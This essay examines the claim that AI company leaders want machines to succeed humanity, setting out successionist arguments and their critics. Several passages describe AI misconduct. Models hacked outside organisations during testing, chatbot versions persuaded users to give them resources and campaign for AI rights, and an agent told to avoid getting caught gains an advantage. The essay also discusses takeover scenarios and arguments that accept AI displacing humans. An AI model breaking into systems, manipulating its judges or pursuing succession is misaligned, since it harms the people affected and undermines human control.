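# Do the leaders of AI companies want machines to succeed humanity? The claim and how to judge it

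## The question and the terms it needs

The heads of several leading AI companies have said that the technology they build could end humanity. Their companies are frontier developers, the small group of firms that make the most capable AI systems: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and a few others. Some of these firms openly pursue superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Critics, employees and the leaders themselves give very different accounts of why the leaders keep building technology they say is so dangerous.

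Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that AI could end humanity, yet he leads a company that works on superintelligence. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, by the philosopher Émile Torres (2025), quotes that line alongside an interview from the same year, in which Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world and that great companies would arise in the meantime. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, quotes him describing the bad case as "lights out for all of us" (January 2023) and OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" (June 2025).

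In May 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). In September 2026 Amodei said that the industry needed to slow down. Altman wrote that the pace "should be slower than it otherwise could be", but added that this did not mean stopping, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reports that later that month the two men urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI and warned that it could outpace humanity's ability to control it.

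The puzzle does not arise for every leader. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has put deception by AI among "longer-term theoretical risks", and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has said that the biggest risk could be missing out. Both remarks come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), a survey of what AI companies and their heads say about extreme risks. The survey also includes a starker case than Altman's. Peng Zhang, who ran the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

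People offer three explanations. The first is that the leaders want machines to succeed humanity and are building the successors. The second is that they fear this outcome but build anyway, mainly because they believe someone else would otherwise get there first. The third is that they don't mean their warnings of extinction, and give them to make their products sound powerful or to benefit in some other way.

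Torres argues for a version of the first. David Krueger, an AI researcher, presented the second to a Canadian parliamentary committee. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he calls the publicity-stunt theory "demonstrably false" and describes chief executives as scared of what they are a few years from building. He says they want someone to defuse the race but generally doubt that anyone can. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, is closer to the third. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that he has called the worries "made up", though he was judging the danger more than anyone's sincerity.

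Different explanations may be true of different people, or of one person at different times, and someone who changes their mind was not necessarily lying before. The Future of Life Institute noted that Altman's tone had softened by 2025, when he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable".

### Five attitudes to extinction

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "want", which people use for largely unrelated attitudes. As an example, five invented speakers each put the chance that AI will kill everyone at ten per cent.

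- Ruth expects it with that probability, and nothing more. She has left her job at an AI company and lobbies for a ban.
- Omar accepts the risk. He runs a laboratory, thinks that the cures AI may bring justify the gamble, and would pay a great deal to get the figure down.
- Ingrid is indifferent. Whether the minds of the next century are human or artificial is all the same to her, and she would not pay a cent to move the figure either way.
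- Walter welcomes it. He thinks machines would make better use of the universe and would be glad to hear that they had taken our place. He is a dentist and does nothing to bring this about.
- Piet aims at it. He picks one design over another because it makes the death of humanity more likely.

The speakers all give the same estimate of the chance of extinction, often called p(doom). Like a doctor's prognosis, it is a forecast and not a wish. Ruth makes this forecast but has none of the other attitudes, so expecting extinction doesn't imply any of them. Suppose each speaker were offered a free switch that would remove the danger and keep the benefits of AI. Ruth and Omar would flip it at once, Ingrid would see no reason to bother, Walter would prefer to leave it alone, and Piet would try to break it.

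Real estimates are less precise than the invented one. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a ten per cent p(doom) can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The figures also measure different things. Amodei's 25 per cent is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could fall well short of extinction, and Musk's 10 to 20 per cent was the chance that AI "goes bad".

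If the leaders mean their warnings, they at least accept the risk, because they continue to build AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the news agency AFP during an AI summit in New Delhi that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). This is a grave charge of recklessness, since the people put at risk never agreed to it, but being reckless is different from wanting the disaster to happen. An airline's poor maintenance, for example, would not show that it wanted crashes. Theories of intention address how far someone who knowingly runs such a risk can disclaim the result.

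Indifference and welcome are easier to confuse. Landymore, in *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, describes a set of technologists whom the writer David A. Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". They would let advanced artificial life loose and, if it surpasses us, so be it. That attitude is closer to Ingrid's indifference than to Walter's welcome. People can also welcome an outcome without aiming for it, and the clearest examples have nothing to do with AI. Torres points out that almost all the thinkers who believe the world would be better without humans reject killing as the means. David Benatar, for example, wants people to stop having children. The Gaia Liberation Front, which calls for engineered pathogens to kill everyone, is a rare exception.

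A speaker can also move from forecasting an outcome to endorsing it without noticing. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, expects ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable to spread because they relieve the distress of thinking about the risk. Only "inevitable" is a prediction, and people who make it may hate the outcome they predict. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who thinks rule by a superintelligence is now unavoidable. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her. He most feared that everyone might die.

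### Four outcomes

His remark depends on a difference that phrases like "the end of humanity" and "replacement" hide. At least four futures go by those names.

In the plainest sense of human extinction, all humans are dead, but definitions of "human" differ. Torres cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who count as human any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not. On Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence could kill all eight billion of us and humanity would survive as the superintelligence. Torres therefore separates terminal extinction, in which our species disappears for good, from final extinction, in which it disappears and leaves no successors. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* explains the distinction. Two people who both say they want to prevent human extinction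 may agree on very little, so an executive's assurance that they want to prevent it is useful only if they use "human" to mean *Homo sapiens*.

Humans could also stay alive but lose control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on the subject never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because disruption is enough. They also summarise earlier work by Bales, who described three routes to disempowerment: AI systems may exercise power over people, undermine people's power to get what they want, or take the key role in deciding humanity's future. Musk seems to expect something like this. He has said that in the long term AI is "gonna be in charge, to be totally frank, not humans". In that remark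 he predicts that humans will lose control, but he doesn't say that they will die or that he wants this to happen.

Humans might instead change into posthumans, beings that descend from us or that we make, with abilities far beyond the human range. The usual proposals are to merge human minds with machines or to upload them, which means copying them into software. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that most of Silicon Valley's believers in a posthuman future want the successors to be "transformed versions" of people, themselves included, and that many of them reject handing the world to a separate race of machines. Torres finds little reassurance in the difference, since our biological species would disappear either way. Someone who hopes to be uploaded would presumably call that survival. The disagreement is partly about what it takes for a person to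 survive, which evidence about executives' motives can't settle.

Delegation is the mildest of the four. A company that lets AI write its code has handed over a task but still decides what the task is for. Chin and colleagues observe that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. Delegation turns into loss of control when people can no longer change the goals. A handover, the deliberate transfer of society's direction to AI while humans are still alive, goes far beyond delegation. It became the subject of a separate dispute in 2026.

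Successionism is the view that AI should succeed humanity, and its critics divide it along similar lines. Control succession means that AI systems steer the future instead of humans. A mild form could be better government, with incorruptible machines doing work that bureaucracies do badly. The strong form holds that humans should give up choosing and judging, even about their own lives. Experiential succession concerns whose experience gives the world its value. Its supporters think a universe in which only AIs felt anything could be as good as ours, or better.

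Neither kind of succession requires the other. If a machine that felt nothing ruled over comfortable but powerless humans, they would have lost control but would still be the beings whose lives mattered. A person could also believe that AI minds will one day count for more than ours and still want humans to keep making the decisions. If an unfeeling machine killed everyone, it would have taken control, and nobody would be left for whom anything could go well or badly. A successionist who cares about experience has good reason to dread that result, so even a leader who favoured succession might sincerely warn against extinction by AI.

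### Whose views count

The claim is about the people who decide what AI companies build and how fast, so the relevant evidence is what founders, chief executives and chief scientists say and do while they hold those posts. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg qualify, as does Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief scientist for artificial general intelligence. Leaders differ even within one company. According to the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, but the leaders of its parent, Google, do not.

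Employees' views should be kept separate from those of their leaders. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, his former colleague Evan Hubinger backed him and put the chance above ten per cent within a decade. Hubinger leads the company's alignment science, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. In the post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he began his estimate with "I personally think", so it should not be attributed to Amodei. Coxon also said that executives who speak soberly to the press express fear in private. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so his account deserves some weight as testimony about leaders, but it is second-hand.

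The same caution applies to evidence for the opposite conclusion. Tech Policy Press repeats a remark by Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, that he meets many people working in AI who believe "it would be good to wipe out people". He may well be right about them, but that doesn't show what any chief executive thinks. Investors' views are even weaker evidence of what chief executives think. Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked him whether the human race should endure, and people often bring up the pause as if it revealed the industry's plans. Thiel's money gives him influence over companies, but his hesitation doesn't show that Altman or Amodei would hesitate too.

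### What motives can settle

People have little reason to trust a promise to keep humans in charge if the person making it would be content to see them replaced, and outsiders cannot check most of what happens inside a laboratory. Liz Bucar (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, argues that leaders' beliefs about the future already shape how AI develops behind closed doors. Lawmakers also have to decide how far to trust a company that asks for regulation. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York assemblyman Alex Bores says that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do "the very opposite", and he points to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory audits in several states. Some rules, however, work the same way whatever a company's motives are. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*,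 asked for one such rule in June 2026, binding tests of AI models like those for aircraft.

How dangerous AI is and what its makers want are separate questions. A well-meaning founder who fears AI could still build a system that kills everyone, and one who wants machines to succeed humanity might never build anything dangerous. Evidence about the danger therefore has to come from the systems. In July 2026, according to ABC7 Los Angeles, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, days after OpenAI admitted that its own AI had broken into the servers of the start-up Hugging Face. But the International AI Safety Report for 2026 found that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In the same article, Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who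 has put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, says that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

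## People who argue that machines should succeed humanity

Some people say openly that machines should take humanity's place, though the best known of them don't run frontier developers. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named this view successionism, but the idea is decades older than the name. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who published *Mind Children* in 1988, was less alarmed than many by future machines because he considered them "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form". In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit quotes both Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who also compares AI systems to children.

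Sutton is the most eminent of today's advocates. He teaches at the University of Alberta and received the 2025 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. He helped lead DeepMind's research office in Edmonton, which opened in 2017. Daniel Faggella's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* introduced him as a research scientist at Keen Technologies, another AI laboratory. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he has since co-founded Oak Lab, which wants to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He told a conference audience that philosophy is just a hobby, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*.

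Faggella is an AI market researcher. He interviews scientists and policy people about what should come after humanity, and he organises invitation-only symposia on creating a "worthy successor". In 2022, Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose followers want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. His company aims to build highly efficient computers and doesn't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic. Sigal Samuel describes both men in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Ginevra Davis, a magazine editor, made one of the fullest recent cases for succession in Arena's *The Silicon Man*.

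None of these five people decides what a frontier developer builds. Their arguments are still relevant to the claim about AI company leaders, because an executive who wanted machines to succeed humanity would presumably have similar reasons.

### Minds without biology

The other arguments for succession all lean on a claim about what makes a life valuable.

1. A life matters because of the mind that lives it: what it feels, thinks and can do.
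2. A mind could exist in silicon as well as in living cells.
3. A machine could therefore matter as much as a human, and to prefer humans for their biology is a prejudice.

David A. Price found this reasoning among the "cheerful apocalyptics", who he reports regard silicon and biology as different substrates, or materials, for the same thing. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes his 2025 Wall Street Journal essay at length. "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," Sutton told him. Faggella told Price that creatures with opposable thumbs would not hold all moral value until the end of the universe; Landymore quotes his original wording. Verdon has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for siding with humans.

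Even if all of this is right, it only establishes equal worth. Two human families matter equally, but that doesn't entitle one to move into the other's house. To argue for succession, an advocate must also claim that machines could have so much more of whatever makes a life valuable that keeping the world for humans would be a waste.

One critic answers this extra step with a parable. Someone walking in a forest meets a stranger who offers a much "forestier" forest, made of plastic plants and drones. The walker prefers real plants because they grow, smell nice, shelter insects and rustle in the wind. The stranger promises plastic plants that do more of each of those things, and calls the walker's attachment backward. The walker can't list everything that makes the forest good, so can't tell what would disappear if someone maximised only the qualities on the list.

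The same critic tries this on the definitions of value that technologists like to propose. If value is complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that could produce a thing, then random noise has the most value. If value is entropy, a thinly dispersed gas is best, and if it is the opposite of entropy, the ideal universe is motionless at absolute zero. Faggella avoids these words and argues for increasing "potentia" instead. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes this to mean roughly "the spark of life". Shapiro, who used to believe in succession, finds the idea mystical.

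Several readers of the parable sided with the stranger. One complained that plastic made the critic's job too easy and imagined a better forest, with trees as big as coastal redwoods, gardens high in the branches, natural handholds for climbers, peaches and walnuts to eat, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night, and nothing that bites. The reader also pointed out that Americans have already replaced most of their forests with worse ones. Loggers have felled 96 per cent of the West Coast's old-growth redwoods, and an invasive fungus has all but eliminated the American chestnut. Anyone who would welcome the old trees back agrees that a replacement can be an improvement. Another reader thought the stranger was right, and felt no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to the machines of that time.

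The imagined forest shows that something could improve on what we have. But the reader who designed it would replace only the poorer forests with it, not every forest on earth, because variety has value too. People would also still be there to enjoy the new forest, whereas if the forest stands for humanity, the replacement removes everyone who might have preferred the original.

The critic proposes that people may defend themselves and their descendants without proving that humans are the best possible use of the universe. A reader objected that this would permit too much, since the founders of AI companies could pursue their own wishes regardless of the critic's arguments, and a powerful AI could claim the universe for itself. The objection is partly persuasive. An ordinary right of self-defence doesn't include a right to take what belongs to others, but the reader noted that machines might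 displace humans gradually without violating anyone's property rights.

The second premise is also unproven. Kulveit warns that nobody understands consciousness well enough to know what replacing humanity would destroy, and that the loss might be permanent. That should worry any successionist who thinks value lies in experience.

### Machines as children

Moravec's metaphor supports a second argument, which depends less on what machines are like and more on how we are related to them.

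1. AI systems descend from us: we design them and train them on what people have written.
2. Good parents don't control their children for life, and are glad when the children surpass them.
3. We should therefore let AI systems become independent, and be glad if they inherit the world.

Davis gives the most detailed defence of the first premise. AI companies train their models on literary masterpieces, textbooks, Wikipedia, tweets and Reddit threads. She argues that a superintelligence trained this way would carry a small impression of nearly everyone who has ever posted online. She compares humanity to the immigrants at Ellis Island who left their old cultures behind for their children's sake. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel something similar over drinks after one of Faggella's symposia. He said that models learn from human text, so the human spirit would live on in them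 even if no humans did, and that "on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it."

Sutton puts most weight on the second premise. He asked Price whether a parent would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. In *The future of AI*, a summary of another talk, he extends the point to politics, arguing that with machines as with people, we should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and look for decentralised cooperation.

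The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the main difficulty in an interview with Sutton. Patel was willing to count AI systems as part of humanity but found little comfort in it, because the Nazis were human too. He argued that people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be very worried about handing them power. He thought AI developers should teach their systems to be honest and to refuse to do harm, as parents spend years teaching their children.

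Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but said that parents can give their children a good education without settling what true morality is. Sutton accepted much of this and added that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", a condition he called very important.

His condition that succession be voluntary is hard to reconcile with his answer to Price, who asked if he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". Few people would agree to be wiped out for that reason. He may mean that a bad process could still have a good result, but then the condition does little to protect anyone.

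The family comparison also supports successionists less than it first appears to. Parents have a lot of control over small children and give it up as the children show they can be trusted, and the law still restrains those children as adults. Most parents also expect to live alongside their grown-up children for decades. Kulveit adds that most humans want their own children to inherit the future. Under succession, machines would inherit it instead of those children.

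### The next step in evolution

Davis and Verdon make a larger claim, that succession belongs to the natural development of life or even of the universe.

1. Over billions of years simple matter has given rise to life, and life to greater and greater intelligence.
2. Digital minds can go much further than biological ones.
3. Machines are therefore the next step, and we should help it along.

Davis argues that biology had to come first. Carbon compounds hold together at ordinary temperatures but break and recombine easily enough for life to start without a designer. Silicon is ideal for the billions of tiny switches in a computer chip, but those switches don't assemble themselves, so intelligent animals have to build the first digital mind. Once it exists, it can copy itself, try a different change on each copy, and keep only the changes that work. A person who underwent experimental brain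 surgery would have no backup copy. Borrowing an image from Elon Musk, Davis concludes that humanity is a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do.

Verdon instead appeals to a theory from physics called dissipative adaptation, associated with the physicist Jeremy England, in which matter tends to rearrange itself to capture and use up more energy. He wants e/acc to help speed up this process. Sutton described four great stages to Patel: dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life produces designed minds. He thinks we should be proud of our part in the last stage.

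Sutton also argued to Patel that succession is inevitable. His argument has four steps: there is no world government or consensus that could prevent it, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. The successors could be AIs or humans augmented by AI. Patel accepted every step. The forecast is serious, but a global agreement to stop would make the first step false, and Sutton doesn't prove that such an agreement is impossible.

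Even a good forecast doesn't show that anyone should welcome the result. Everyone will die, but that doesn't justify helping people to die sooner, and a process isn't good just because physics makes it probable. Sutton told Patel that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and that the country needed change, but would have been wise to ask what kind of change before supporting it, since the Bolshevik Revolution followed. Sutton answered that we should try to make the future good, but should recognise our limits and not feel entitled to have things our way because we were here first. He does accept that some successions would be worse than others.

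Evolution may even select for the wrong machines. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that companies and armies will compete by adopting whichever AI agents work best, and that these will tend to be selfish. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options. It may rarely use them, but it does better when a crime would be profitable and nobody would notice, so other companies copy it. AI could go through millions of generations in a human lifetime, which would give such small advantages plenty of time to add up. The eventual successor might be very good at spreading and have no other quality that a successionist admires.

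Davis recognizes part of this problem. She discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment in which humans discover that aliens bred them for food. That would explain why we exist and what we are for, but hardly anyone would accept it as the meaning of life. Davis concludes that building superintelligence can be humanity's purpose only if the superintelligence is good. She calls this the "most tenuous" part of her case.

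### Better minds than ours

Her case for that part is the argument that gives people the most direct reason to want succession.

1. The future will be better if the minds in it are wiser, kinder or happier.
2. Humans are nowhere near the limit of any of these qualities, and machines could get much closer.
3. The future will therefore be better if we make way for such machines.

Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked his guests in New York: if AI could carry the flame much further and have experiences of bliss that humans can't imagine, shouldn't we let it? Davis argues that if humans have value because they are loving, clever or creative, then something with more of those qualities is possible and would be better. She finds the same hope in an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, when he was 17. Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence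 would be more likely than any human to discover what is right and to act on it. By about 2005 he had changed his mind, and he later became the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would probably destroy everything people care about.

According to Davis, Yudkowsky came to believe that the universe contains no goodness for a machine to find. She replies that if nothing really matters, we lose nothing when machines replace us. If something does matter, she argues, it is part of the universe and not just a quirk of carbon-based brains, so silicon minds should be able to find it too.

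Her dilemma leaves out a common view, that human lives matter to the people who live them whether or not they matter objectively. Samuel writes that value is always value to someone, "And we're valuable to us." The second half of the dilemma also has a gap, because a machine could find out what is good and not care, just as successful fraudsters often understand very well what honesty requires.

Most of the disagreement, though, is about the word "could". Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable, and then using the much stronger claim that the succession we would get if we did nothing to prevent it would be good. Faggella partly answers this by asking for a *worthy* successor. He wants people to work out what would make a machine worthy before they build it, which excludes many of the machines a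 careless company might produce.

But somebody would have to judge whether a particular machine was worthy. Kulveit mentions versions of ChatGPT that convinced some users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. These systems had become good at influencing people without making much progress in moral philosophy. A more capable system could presumably convince its judges that it was worthy even if it wasn't.

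Kulveit would rather improve humans first. He thinks individuals could become much wiser and humanity as a whole could improve even more. Our descendants could then decide about succession for themselves. One reader called this unrealistic because AI advances far faster than human biology. Another thought it conceded too much, because most people would object to their line dying out even if humans had already become as intelligent as they ever could.

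### Why the idea might spread

Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but most of his essay is about why people would adopt it.

His explanation starts with someone who builds advanced AI. Such a person usually knows the argument that machines much more powerful than us might not leave us in control, yet works every day to make them more powerful. This is uncomfortable, because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. The thought of extinction is also dreadful, and it is sad to imagine that machines will make human skill and creativity irrelevant. People also want to be on the winning side, and a few centuries of progress have taught them to expect new technology to be good for them.

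Kulveit treats culture as a search process in which people combine old ideas in new ways. Most combinations fail, but those that relieve a common tension spread. He argues that successionism offers a lot of relief because it lets AI developers believe that their work is heroic, that history is on their side and that the future will be good even if humans aren't in it. In his account, it combines existing contempt for humanity, theories of inevitable progress, and the wider moral concern that people learned from campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals. He expects the pressure to be strongest among people who work close to the most advanced systems, and to grow as those systems improve.

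Kulveit offers no measurements, and some of the history doesn't fit his explanation well. Moravec was writing about mind children in 1988, and the Extropians, a futurist group in the San Francisco area, looked forward to machine superintelligence in the 1980s and 1990s. Nobody was close to building one then, so they had little to feel guilty about. Kulveit could reply that he is explaining why old ideas spread now, not where they came from. A reader of his essay objected more directly that most successionists never felt the distress, because they assume that progress is good and don't think seriously about what could go wrong. Someone could test this by surveying AI researchers who favour succession about how worried they were before they came to that view.

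If Kulveit is right, the number of people in AI laboratories who accept successionism is weak evidence about whether it is true, because they would be drawn to it whether or not it were true. His explanation does not show that successionism is false, since people can believe something true because it comforts them. The explanation also applies to many other beliefs. Kulveit lists "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" among the ideas that relieve the same tension, and another reader thought a very similar essay could be written about the people who warn of AI's dangers. Whether succession would be good depends on arguments like the four above.

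### How common the view is

Estimates of how many people favour succession are mostly impressions. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, writes that it "doesn't seem like a popular or common position". She says most of the people she meets want humanity to survive, but she has overheard some say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took our place. Shapiro describes a "growing, but still small" chorus of supporters, and Price calls succession a niche position with influential believers.

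Jaron Lanier told Price that the number of believers was small, "but they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". This seems to conflict with his remark that he meets many people with such views, but both could be true if he often hears such talk from the same circle. He says it is a regular topic at researchers' dinners and parties, where people may also say shocking things for fun.

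Samuel thinks successionism is no longer a fringe view. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium Faggella held in New York in September 2025, as did people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. They didn't necessarily agree with their host. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella congratulated him on his courage and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

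Samuel also points to e/acc's rich supporters. The investor Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his online profile and invested in Verdon's company. Their support is weak evidence that they want machines to replace us, because the movement also attracts people who only want faster technology and fewer rules. Andreessen himself has written that humans will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology".

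A large poll would be better evidence than any of this, but the best-known one doesn't measure support for succession. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016, asked them to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. To count successionists, a pollster would have to ask whether respondents would approve of machines succeeding humanity, and would need separate answers from executives and their staff.

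The wording of the question would matter a great deal because, as Torres points out, some people hope to become the successors themselves. After the symposium, Samuel met a biologist who was excited about merging with AI, though he expected only a select group of humans to do so. The AI researcher sitting beside her did not mind if no humans did. Both men might have said yes if asked whether AI should succeed humanity.

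## The charge that the heads of AI companies share this aim

Critics make a narrow and a wide version of the charge. The narrow version is that successionist ideas have reached people with power over AI. The wide version, which Émile Torres set out in October 2026, is that most of Silicon Valley, including many people who reject successionism, is working towards human extinction.

### How far the ideas have reached

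Sigal Samuel makes the narrow charge. She counts laboratory staff and policy people among Faggella's guests, and argues in Vox that the rich supporters of successionism are building political power. She writes that several of them want to escape democratic governments by founding colonies in space or self-governing cities on Earth, and that they have won favour with the Trump administration. Balaji Srinivasan, a leading promoter of such cities, has invested in Verdon's company. Torres names the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström as another recent writer on successionism. Häggström (2026), in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, wants to restrain AI development as a whole.

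Successionist ideas could do harm even if no chief executive held them, as the guest argues in a podcast interview that Qureshi summarises. So few people have the skill to build frontier AI, she says, that their private beliefs may affect decisions for a whole civilisation. An engineer content to see machines inherit the world might, for example, put less effort into the tests that would catch a dangerous one. The guest is also troubled that prominent people can't agree that humans should stay in control.

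Samuel's evidence about the leaders themselves is weaker. She says that technology heavyweights have come on board, and her example from a frontier developer is Sam Altman's post to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". The post is a boast about speed and probably a joke, and a rival who thought Verdon's philosophy ridiculous could have written it. It does show that Altman knew of e/acc and was comfortable bantering with its founder.

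Investments aren't much better evidence. Garry Tan may have backed Verdon's company only because he thinks people will pay a lot for very efficient computers. Neither Tan nor Marc Andreessen runs a frontier developer anyway.

To show that a leader holds this view, critics would need them to have said in earnest, preferably more than once, that they would approve of machines replacing humanity. The critics' closest example is Larry Page of Google, but the story that he sided with the machines comes largely from Elon Musk, who fell out with Page over the issue.

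Reports sometimes blur the difference between AI researchers and the heads of AI companies. Landymore's article, headlined "Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind", relies on an essay by David A. Price, and the passage that Slashdot quotes from it gives Richard Sutton as the example. Sutton is a top figure in AI research, but he has never been secretive about his opinions, and he doesn't run any of the companies that the headline brings to mind.

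The narrow charge is therefore well supported for some employees and investors, and poorly supported for the people in charge.

### Torres's wider charge

Torres thinks that journalists who look only for successionists will miss most of the people they should worry about. Torres describes the successionists as wanting to build separate machines that displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". In Torres's view, their quarrel with the people who hope to become posthuman themselves is only about which kind of human extinction would be best. The argument goes roughly like this:

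1. Most people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to exist, whether they build them or turn into them.
2. Posthumans would be far more capable than we are, so they would run the world.
3. Ordinary humans would then be useless to them, and would still take up space, energy and materials that posthumans could use for something else.
4. Posthumans would therefore have no reason to keep ordinary humans, who would soon die out.
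5. To work for a posthuman future is therefore, in effect, to work for the extinction of our species.

Torres acknowledges that some people hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, in which posthumans arrive and ordinary humans live on beside them. In the replacement view, posthumans take our place. Torres calls only supporters of replacement outright pro-extinctionists, but thinks the difference would hardly matter in practice because coexistence is "totally implausible".

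The claim about "most people" rests on quotations, and nobody has counted how many hold the view. Torres was more careful in an earlier Truthdig article, *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, which separates the belief that the future will be digital from the belief that it ought to be. Torres writes that almost everyone in Silicon Valley holds the first belief, because they think nothing can stop technological progress, but says only that "many" hold the second.

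Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* extends the charge to two of the companies' strongest opponents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it soon. The article points out that they do want superintelligence eventually, once people know how to control it. Torres has some grounds for suspicion about Yudkowsky's values, since Yudkowsky has said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, though he added that this isn't the choice we face. But Yudkowsky wants the work on superintelligence to stop and Altman leads it, so a label that fits both men can't explain much about why Altman does that work.

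#### Would posthumans keep us?

Torres's reasoning about the fate of ordinary humans assumes that posthumans would keep only what was useful to them, but we look after elderly relatives, medieval churches and animals that do nothing for us. Posthumans who had started out as people might care a great deal about parents, children or old friends who had chosen to stay human.

The posthumans that Torres describes could also leave us the Earth and lose very little energy. They live in computer simulations powered by Dyson swarms, vast fleets of solar collectors around a star, and less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on the Earth.

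Torres could answer that even if posthumans would barely notice what it took to spare us, they might not be willing to do it. Something has to make them want to spare us, and that wish has to last for as long as they have the power to get rid of us, because a single lapse could be enough, even after a thousand years. Torres also warns that posthumans could come to see our disappearance as a kindness, and quotes Yudkowsky wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around.

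Our past treatment of other species supports both sides. In an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026, Musk predicted that a superintelligence would treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule us. He meant this as a fairly hopeful picture. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026, its title beginning "Musk's latest interview") gives the conversation in Chinese. Some chimpanzees are alive in reserves because some humans like them, but the species is endangered, mostly because of other humans who meant it no particular harm.

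So Torres has shown that coexistence would be precarious. But "totally implausible" is too strong, because it treats as settled a guess about the feelings of beings who don't exist yet.

#### From a consequence to a wish

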